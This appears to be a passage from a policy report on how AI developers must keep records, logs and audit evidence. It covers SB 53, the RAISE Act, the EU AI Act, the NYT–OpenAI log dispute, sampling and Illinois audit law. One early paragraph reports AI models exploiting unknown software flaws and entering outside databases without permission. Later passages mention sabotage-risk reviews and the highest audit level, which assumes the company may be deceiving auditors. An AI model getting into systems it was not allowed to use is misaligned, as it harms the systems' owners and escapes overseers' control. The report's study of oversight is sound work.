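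The law also requires developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification. It doesn't specify how long the earlier version must stay online, so researchers who want to compare versions should save their own copies.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes the law as a way of producing evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose information about them, and public bodies check their claims. Over that year, AI models were documented exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission, risks that had been hypothetical. The law has also been a model for legislation in New York and Illinois.

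The Carnegie report nevertheless finds that much is still unsettled, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain that concern, because it includes loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. An AI agent that broke into a database and hurt nobody would often fall outside the definition.

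There is also little official evidence from the first year. The state doesn't have to produce its first annual incident report until January 2027, and that report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The law depends on officials being able to check what companies claim, but it lets companies discard most of the material officials would use to check.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York originally planned to require much more. The first version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that developers would have had to keep these records and the test results for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. They would also have had to keep an unredacted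 copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of every revision, for the same period.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article, including that duty, and replaced it with one modelled on California's. The new transparency section does not require developers to keep records that would let anyone repeat a test. Like SB 53, it requires them to keep only the information they redact from their publications, for five years. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

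The change is large in practice. If a developer releases a model in January 2027 and withdraws it in January 2031, the original text would have required the developer to keep its test records until January 2036. Under the current text, the developer need not keep those records at all, and it could delete the unredacted version of its launch report in January 2032, assuming the five years start on publication.

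*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement for the original act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office may add reporting or publication requirements. The office might use that power to obtain more detail about tests, but a duty to report something doesn't by itself require anyone to keep the evidence for it. The replacement also lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

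### What financial firms must keep

US financial regulation is an example of a fuller set of duties. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers must keep their main ledgers for at least six years and communications about the business, including internal ones, for at least three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years. A firm must keep some documents, such as the minutes of board meetings, for as long as it exists.

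The rule also covers how firms store electronic records. A firm can use a format that nobody can overwrite, or a system that logs each change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an examiner can recreate the original. The EU's log provisions and the California and New York retention rules have no storage requirement as specific as this, so a developer could meet them with an ordinary folder that its staff can edit.

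A separate standard, AS 1215, requires auditors of companies listed in the United States to keep their own working papers for seven years from the date they allow the client to use their report. The standard is set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors. The working papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the auditors did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions. They must also include significant evidence that contradicts those conclusions. After the deadline for assembling the file, auditors may not delete anything. They may add to it, but must record a date, a name and a reason for each addition.

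AS 1215 resembles the duty that New York dropped, because both require records that let an outsider check the work. AS 1215 does more to protect contrary evidence. Developers may reasonably object that a trade or a bank balance is easier to record than the behaviour of an AI system, and that usage logs can be far larger and more personal than ledgers. These objections are weaker for test results and release decisions, which take up little space and seldom concern members of the public.

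### The periods compared

| Rule | Who keeps what | How long, and from when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems: technical documentation, quality-management documents, declaration of compliance | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers: automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months; start not stated |
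| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models: technical documentation | No period in the article |
| Code of Practice, Transparency chapter | Developers who sign: previous versions of model documentation | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models: descriptions of the model, its evaluations and safety measures | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
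| The same chapter | The same developers: information about serious incidents | At least 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later |
| The same chapter | The same developers: key decisions about risk | No period stated |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: information redacted from their publications | 5 years; start not stated |
| New York, amended RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers: information redacted from their publications | 5 years; start not stated |
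| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Securities firms: main ledgers; business communications | At least 6 years; at least 3 years |
| PCAOB AS 1215 | Auditors of listed companies: their working papers | 7 years from the release of the audit report |

### What would be left of the hiring tool in 2034?

California's and New York's laws wouldn't help the researchers, because the hiring company doesn't train frontier models. The AI Act does cover the tool. If the company kept everything for the minimum period and no longer, its records would disappear in this order:

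| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The Act's rules for hiring tools begin to apply |
| 6 March 2028 | The tool goes live, and the ten-year period for documents starts |
| 6 September 2028 | The company may delete the first day's logs |
| September 2029 | The company changes its instructions, and the tool begins to recommend fewer applicants over fifty |
| March 2030 | The company withdraws the tool; by the end of the month, it may have deleted every log from before the change |
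| September 2030 | The company may delete the last logs |
| 2034 | The researchers ask whether the tool was unfair |
| March 2038 | The company may delete the technical documentation |

In 2034 the documents would still have to be kept for four more years, but the last logs could have been deleted more than three years earlier. The log entry recording the 41 points an applicant received on 12 November 2029 could lawfully have been deleted on 12 May 2030.

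Even a prompt investigation might have come too late. Detecting the September 2029 change in the tool's recommendations requires comparing scores from before and after it. The company deletes each score after six months, so by the end of March 2030 it has none from before the change. A regulator who opened the logs in April would find that the tool recommended older applicants half as often as younger ones, but couldn't tell from the logs whether it had always done so.

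The six records that the researchers need would have fared as follows:

| Record | Must it still exist in 2034? |
|---|---|
| Applications and scores | No, even if the company logged them |
| Applicants' ages | The Act doesn't require anyone to record them |
| Dated series of versions | Partly; the documentation must describe relevant changes, but perhaps not every edit to the instructions |
| Employers' cut-off scores and final decisions | No, though national employment law might require employers to keep some of them |
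| Working copy of the tool | No; Article 18 covers documents about the system, not the system itself |
| Tests, approvals, waivers and complaints | Test reports, yes; the others only where they form part of the required documentation |

The records in the last row are the most likely to help the researchers. The signed test reports could show that the company launched the tool without checking how it treated older applicants. The quality-management documents must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, so the researchers could learn who was supposed to approve the launch. But they might not learn who actually approved it, or that a manager had waived the age test.

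A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model also depends on that model's supplier. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) finds that such companies can struggle to get the technical information they need to show that they comply with the Act. Article 25 requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will provide. The company could use that agreement to require the supplier to give notice before deleting an old model, or to store the model until 2038.

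The Act therefore allows the logs needed to measure a system's effects to be deleted while the documents about that system are still kept. From those documents, the researchers could establish what the company had planned and tested, and perhaps that it had been careless, but not whether the tool had marked down any older people, or how many.

The retention periods used in finance would have been long enough. If the company had kept each log entry for six years, as securities firms keep their ledgers, the researchers would have had scores from before and after the September 2029 change throughout 2034. If it had kept them for seven years, as auditors must keep their papers, the researchers would have had every score the company logged. In either case, the company would also have been storing job applications from people it had helped to reject, years after the last of them received a decision.

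## How can user logs be kept for study without harming privacy?

The hiring tool's logs would have contained the scores the researchers needed, alongside people's names, addresses, work histories and perhaps an explanation of a year off work due to illness. Logs of real use are the best evidence of a system's effects because they show what people asked for and what they got. They are also dated, so a researcher can compare one year with the next. But they leave things out, such as whether someone who asked a medical question went on to see a doctor.

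OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that people type things such as household budgets, wedding vows and confidential business plans into ChatGPT. Removing names from the logs may not protect these users. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. A long chatbot conversation usually reveals more about a person than a search query does.

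### What data protection law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. It may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require. A developer that keeps chats for 30 days to catch misuse can explain why it needs that long, but it would struggle to justify keeping them for ten years because somebody might later have a question.

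The GDPR lets organisations store personal data for longer than it otherwise allows if they use the data only for scientific research or statistics and protect the people concerned, for example by replacing names with codes. Coded data still count as personal because someone with the key can reverse the coding, while truly anonymous data fall outside the regulation. A developer that wants its logs to be useful for research should therefore decide early what it will keep, for which kinds of study, and when it will delete the rest.

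The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies alongside these limits. Buscemi and colleagues note that checks on record-keeping under the Act often borrow GDPR procedures, such as impact assessments. An auditor might have to confirm on the same visit that a company kept its logs long enough but not too long.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case in New York has tested what happens when nobody makes these decisions in advance. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI products. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and in April 2025 the federal courts sent a dozen of them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

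The news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. But OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days if the user deleted it or had chosen not to save it. In January 2025 the Times and the Daily News asked for an order requiring OpenAI to keep everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused and told the two sides to discuss it further, but they didn't reach agreement. On 13 May 2025 she told OpenAI to keep and separately store every output log it would normally have erased from then on, according to the publishers' joint filing, News Plaintiffs (2026).

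Ten days later, OpenAI asked her to withdraw the order. It argued that users own their conversations and had chosen to delete them, and that keeping everything would require costly new infrastructure. It also said that the publishers were only guessing that deleted chats were more likely to contain their articles. The publishers themselves estimated that 0.006 per cent of the data might be relevant. OpenAI compared the order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting emails in case some of them contained a copied article.

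OpenAI also offered the publishers two random samples with identifying details removed. One would be drawn from the conversations it normally kept, and the other from those plus the ones it would normally have deleted. Experts could then have tested whether deletion affected the evidence. The publishers turned down the offer.

Wang soon clarified that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. It also didn't affect business customers whose contracts say OpenAI never stores their data. Judge Stein then rejected OpenAI's objections. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings. The Decoder reported that some companies saw the order as a possible breach of contract by OpenAI, and experts advised people not to share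 sensitive data with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, according to its chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*. OpenAI could resume its usual deletions but had to preserve the logs it had already saved under the order (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs*). Lightcap described these logs as limited data from April to September 2025 that only a small legal and security team could open. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

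### The 20 million conversations

The two sides also disagreed about which conversations the publishers could read. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. It offered targeted searches and high-level usage data instead, according to Digital Watch's *New York Times lawsuit prompts OpenAI to strengthen privacy protections*.

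In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and News Plaintiffs (2025) called its concern for privacy "simply a pretext". When she refused, OpenAI appealed to Stein. Its objection, OpenAI (2025), cites Paul Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), an article about how anonymisation fails. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

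By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. Wang said this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". A tool that blanks out every name will also blank out the names in a copied news article, which could hide the copying that the publishers were looking for. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

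In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after agreeing with the publishers on how to protect users' identities. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes the order. These logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They could therefore show what the filter changed.

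In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and continued to do so after the May 2025 order. They say that OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. They also accuse it of telling the court that it couldn't search its logs when it had already done so. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying.

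OpenAI disputes this. In August it replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). In October it used the sample in its own defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations. The publishers object that the sample under-represents chats in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web.

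Both sides have asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no permission. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that, as of 24 November 2026, the written arguments in the authors' part of the case were complete and the court had not scheduled a hearing.

### Retention ordered after the fact

The preservation order came more than sixteen months after the Times sued and almost two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, so it couldn't bring back anything OpenAI had already erased. It also left an uneven record, because OpenAI holds deleted chats from April to September 2025 but few from before or after. A researcher who compared all stored chats from August with all those from December might mistake the shortage of deleted chats in December for a change in how people used ChatGPT. The privacy warnings may also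 have changed what people typed while the order was in force.

Saved logs can still be hard to use. OpenAI stores them in searchable form for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. It told the court that retrieving and cleaning even 20 million compressed conversations would take weeks. Yet News Plaintiffs say that the 78 million conversations in one of the later collections were already searchable and stripped of identifying details. If so, OpenAI had an internal record that could have served outsiders much sooner and less intrusively than an order to save everything.

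OpenAI would have done better to set aside a small random sample of conversations every month from the launch, remove identifying details, and give a hash of each month's file to an outside witness. The sample would have covered the whole period and exposed far fewer people. Nobody could have suspected OpenAI of choosing the conversations with the lawsuit in mind. Researchers could also have used the sample with the right permissions, whereas OpenAI may use the data it saved under the order only to meet legal obligations.

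### How large does a sample have to be?

A developer can keep the full text of a small random sample of conversations and delete the rest. This works well for measuring how often something happens and whether the rate changes between versions. The sample size required depends mainly on how rare the event is.

Suppose that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of every 10,000. If *p* is that rate and *n* is the number of conversations in the sample, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95 per cent:

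n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

A handy shortcut is to divide three by the rate, which gives 30,000. But seeing one case says little about whether the problem is getting worse. To detect a rise from a rate of *p*₁ in one version to *p*₂ in the next, a researcher needs about this many conversations from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, which is the chance of wrongly finding a change if the rate hasn't changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the formula gives about 235,000 conversations per version. The researcher would expect about 24 cases in the first sample and 47 in the second.

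| What the researcher wants to find | Size of random sample needed |
|---|---|
| At least one case of an event that occurs once in 10,000 conversations | 30,000 |
| At least one word-for-word copy of an article, at the rate OpenAI's expert reported | 2.5 million |
| A rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 between two versions | 235,000 per version |
| The same rise among a group that makes up 1 per cent of users | 23.5 million per version |
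| A fall from 40 to 20 per cent in the share of applicants over fifty whom the hiring tool recommends | About 80 applicants over fifty from before the change and 80 from after it |

The figure for copied articles comes from 24 cases in 20 million, or one in about 833,000. A sample of 30,000 conversations would have had less than a 4 per cent chance of including at least one. All these calculations assume that conversations are independent. If a few heavy users supply most of the conversations, the researcher needs a larger sample.

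The same formula shows a weakness in OpenAI's offer of two samples. If deleted chats were a tenth of the total and contained some harm at a rate of 2 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for kept chats, the sample that mixes both would have a rate of 1.1 in 10,000. Telling 1.1 from 1 would take more than 16 million conversations in each sample, while comparing deleted chats directly with kept ones would take only 235,000 of each.

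Rare harms and small groups therefore call for targeted retention, in which the developer keeps a larger share of the conversations most likely to matter. It might keep every chat that drew a complaint or set off a safety filter, plus a random one in 100 of the rest. If researchers find 30 harmful chats in the first set and two in the second, each of those two stands for about 100, so they would estimate 230 across the whole service. With only two cases the estimate is very rough, but it suggests that the filter and the complaints miss most harmful chats, which the researchers could not have learned from the first set alone.

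Targeting reduces privacy because, to keep more conversations from a small group, such as people with a particular illness, the developer has to know who belongs to it. Chats that set off a safety filter may also include the most painful ones on the service. These records need tighter access controls than an ordinary sample, and the developer should remove identifying details early.

### Keeping less than the conversation

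A developer can also save monthly counts from the logs and then delete the logs. These aggregate statistics can track a known measure for decades. If the hiring company had saved a monthly table of recommendations by age group, the researchers in 2034 would have seen the share for applicants over fifty fall from 40 to 20 per cent after September 2029. But they couldn't have compared applicants with similar experience unless the table also grouped applicants by experience, and they couldn't have studied anything else that nobody had decided to count.

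Even counts can reveal individuals. If one table covers 41 applicants and a corrected version covers 40, the difference is one person's result. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each published number. At a common setting, the noise shifts a count by about one on average. That hardly affects a count of 400, but it can make a count of two meaningless, so the method hides small groups as well as individuals.

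Automated summaries don't require anyone to choose categories beforehand. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description without personal details, and software then groups similar descriptions. Staff see only the groups above a minimum size. Anthropic described a system of this kind, called Clio, in 2024. Summaries can show new uses appearing and old ones fading, but they lose the exact wording and leave out whatever is too rare to form a group. If the developer replaces the model that writes the summaries, an apparent change in users' habits may come from the new model. Running both models on the same month of conversations would show how much their summaries differ.

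Even when software analyzes the conversations, other people may still read them. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Some questions, such as whether a person comes to rely more on a chatbot over two years, require the full text of user logs over a long period. A secure research room lets approved people study these logs on the developer's equipment without taking copies away. This keeps more of the evidence than a summary does, but researchers see only what the developer has put there, and other people can't easily repeat their work.

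The copyright case shows how much an inspection room depends on whoever runs it. OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a room in San Francisco. The publishers describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and say that OpenAI's engineers later erased their programs and search results. OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for a change to the machine, and that this change wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive and lost no data. An independent host that logged every change to the machines could have settled the dispute.

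Users can also donate their logs by downloading their chat histories and giving them to researchers, who can follow the same person across several companies' products and add a yearly questionnaire about work or health. No other method in this section links conversations so directly to what happened in someone's life. But volunteers may differ from other users, and they can remove embarrassing chats before donating. Their conversations may also mention friends or patients who never agreed to take part. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, came from people who agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT, so it may contain few people who already paid for it. Donation would have helped little with the hiring tool, because applicants could have donated their applications but probably never saw their scores.

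For that tool, a fairly small archive would have been enough. Suppose it scored a million applications across its 21 versions. For each version, the company could have kept 400 random applications from people over fifty and 400 from younger people, with names and addresses removed, and deleted the rest after six months. The archive would then hold 16,800 applications, less than 2 per cent of the total. For each version with enough applicants, the sample would give researchers a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point gap between the age groups. The company would have had to record ages, tell applicants about the archive, and choose the sample without looking at the scores.

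## Who may see the records, and on what terms?

Suppose the hiring company still has that archive of 16,800 applications in 2034. The researchers ask for a copy, and the company refuses, citing the applicants' privacy and its own trade secrets. The EU's AI Act gives independent researchers no right to demand one. A regulator could probably get the archive by asking for it, and a court could order the company to produce it if a rejected applicant had sued in time. An auditor hired by the company could read it if the contract allowed.

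| Reader | What they can usually obtain | What they can do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | System cards, published safety policies, redacted reports | Compare versions, spot contradictions, put pressure on the developer | The developer chose the contents and need not answer questions |
| Regulators | Documents named in law, and often more on request | Order changes, impose fines | Few expert staff; they must keep much of it secret |
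| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract or the law grants, often including unredacted documents and interviews | Give an informed opinion on the developer's claims | The developer usually chooses and pays them |
| Independent researchers | Public material, tests of the product, logs that users donate | Publish and repeat each other's work | No general right to anything else |
| Courts | Almost anything relevant to a case | Award damages, draw conclusions from missing evidence | Someone has to sue, and the evidence often stays sealed |

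For a high-risk system such as the hiring tool, the AI Act entitles regulators to the technical documentation, the training and testing data, and any logs the company still controls. They can demand the source code only if the documents and data prove insufficient. Regulators must also protect trade secrets, so the public might learn little except that the company paid a fine.

Courts can order broader access, but only for the purposes of a case. The news publishers suing OpenAI won access to tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations, but a sociologist who wanted to use them to study loneliness would have had no claim to them.

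### The case for confidential audits, and for public records

Brundage and colleagues argue that published information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. They expect this problem to grow because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where outsiders can't test them, and may publish less about their safeguards so that criminals can't learn how to defeat them.

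A public product can also give a misleading picture of the company behind it. A frontier developer has many systems, including early versions for partners, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything on sale. Even if the main product is safe, one of the others may not be. A company can also guard its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, and a thief who took the weights could run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making.

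One weakness of confidential audits is that the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators in 2025 generally worked under confidential contracts, and that some system cards didn't name them. Readers can't judge how much to trust a result without knowing who ran the test, on what terms, and what they were allowed to see.

Public records also outlast an auditor's access, which normally ends with the contract. A researcher in 2034 doesn't need anyone's permission to use a system card that somebody saved in 2028. Anyone can check a public document for mistakes, including people the developer would never have hired. Auditors also need published claims to verify. If a developer has never said publicly how it tests for a danger, an auditor can still examine the tests, but nobody can hold the developer to a promise. Brundage and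 colleagues accept much of this and write that companies could and should publish more than they do.

### AI Assurance Levels

The word "audit" can describe anything from three weeks of testing to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but at the highest they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

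| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main records and access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; an organisation chart; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
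| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs; records of how the company used its computing power; safety cases; release decisions; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditors didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin; internal messages about safety | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
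| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; hardware to take apart; short-notice visits to buildings and staff | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

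The levels differ in what an auditor could honestly conclude. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could say that they had repeated some of the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. After an AAL-3 audit, the auditor could say that the company's computing records ruled out an undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

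In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

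An AAL-1 audit can go ahead with a working model and some statements from the company, but an AAL-2 audit also needs test logs and records of decisions. A developer that has thrown these away can't get a higher level of assurance later.

The levels apply to companies that train frontier models, so they do not cover the hiring company, though they might cover the supplier of its base model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if auditors have also examined that model.

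### Findings that expire

An audit finding describes a system as it was on a particular day. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If any of these changed materially, the finding would automatically lapse or be downgraded until an auditor reviewed it.

The auditors might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor for changes in settings and behaviour.

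The hiring tool shows why an annual audit isn't enough. It had 21 versions in two years, each lasting about five weeks on average. An auditor who tested it at launch and again a year later would have examined only two of them and missed the September 2029 version, which began to mark down older applicants. Under the expiry rule, the second audit's finding on age would have lapsed when the company rewrote its instructions, and customers would have known that nobody had checked the new version.

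Deciding which changes matter is harder. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold like the one for financial audits, where an error counts if it is large enough to affect investors' decisions. If every edit cancelled a finding, the hiring tool would almost never have a valid one, but if only a new base model did, findings would have stayed valid after the September 2029 change.

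Expired findings should stay on record. A researcher in 2034 would want to know that an auditor approved an AI tool in March 2028, which conditions the approval depended on, and the day it lapsed. A public register that showed only current certificates would leave out that history.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois has turned part of this idea into law. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as very similar to California's and New York's, except that it requires audits, which no other state does.

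The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, it requires developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53 to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that first passes the thresholds after that date has 90 days before the duty applies.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks. Like California's law, that section requires a published risk framework and a report with each new model. The developer must also follow the framework, review it yearly and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risks. The auditor therefore judges the developer largely against a framework the developer wrote, much like in the privacy assessments that gave Google a perfect score. The audit doesn't directly cover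 the separate duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The resulting report must contain:

- a judgement on whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material departures from the rules, with the reasons for them and recommendations
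- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Either may ask to see the report, but the law lets the developer redact that copy too, so the hired auditor may see more than the state does. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

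Members of the public can't obtain the redacted material through a freedom of information request, because the law exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by officials. As with California's frameworks, the law doesn't state how long the redacted report must stay online.

The law doesn't set an assurance level. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these are still being developed for AI. A thorough auditor could use the right of access to do something like an AAL-2 audit, while a less ambitious one might read the framework, interview a few managers and report substantial compliance.

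The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can bring a case. A developer that skipped its first audit could be fined no more than the estimated cost of a single AAL-2 audit, and bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

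### Could a later auditor check an earlier one?

SB 315 requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", the longest retention period in the three state laws. If "a frontier model" means the model the audit covered, the developer must keep the report on a model withdrawn in March 2030 until March 2035. If it means any frontier model the developer has in use, the developer could have to keep every report for as long as it stays in the business.

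The evidence behind the report has much less protection. The Illinois law lets developers restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" and make auditors work on the company's premises. It doesn't require either side to keep the auditor's working papers or the documents the auditor read. The developer must keep the passages it redacted from its own publications, but only for five years.

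Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2028 and publishes a redacted launch report. That autumn, an auditor spends six weeks in the developer's offices, reads 4,000 documents without taking any away, and reports that the developer followed its framework. The developer withdraws the model in March 2030. In 2034 a second auditor doubts the finding. The first auditor's report still exists and describes the methods used and the kinds of document reviewed. But the developer could have destroyed the unredacted launch report in March 2033, if the five-year retention period began on publication, and perhaps most of the 4,000 documents long before. The second auditor can't tell whether any surviving documents are the ones the first auditor read or later versions.

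The second auditor could therefore check whether the report is consistent and whether its conclusion follows from the evidence it describes, but not whether that evidence was real. Auditors of US-listed companies, by contrast, must keep their own working papers for seven years. Brundage and colleagues similarly say an AI auditor should record the procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor or an oversight body to repeat the work.

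A developer could meet that standard without exposing its secrets. The first auditor could list a hash of every document they read and attach the list to the report. The list would be only 128 kilobytes and, for long documents, would reveal nothing about the contents. The documents and the auditor's notes could stay in a sealed archive, held on the developer's premises or by an independent custodian, for as long as the report has to last. A second auditor could open the archive and confirm that each document matched its hash.

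SB 315 permits this arrangement but doesn't require it. A developer could argue that its power to restrict note-taking covers the list of hashes. Illinois could fix this by stating that security rules may limit where an auditor's papers are kept but may not prevent anyone from keeping them.

### California, Virginia and the companies' pledge

California has begun by regulating auditors rather than requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, CIO Dive reports. A state agency will bring together working groups to set standards for these organisations under the law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group whose staff testified on the California bills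 and suggested wording for the Illinois bill.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits covered by the law. Auditors must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law's rules. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

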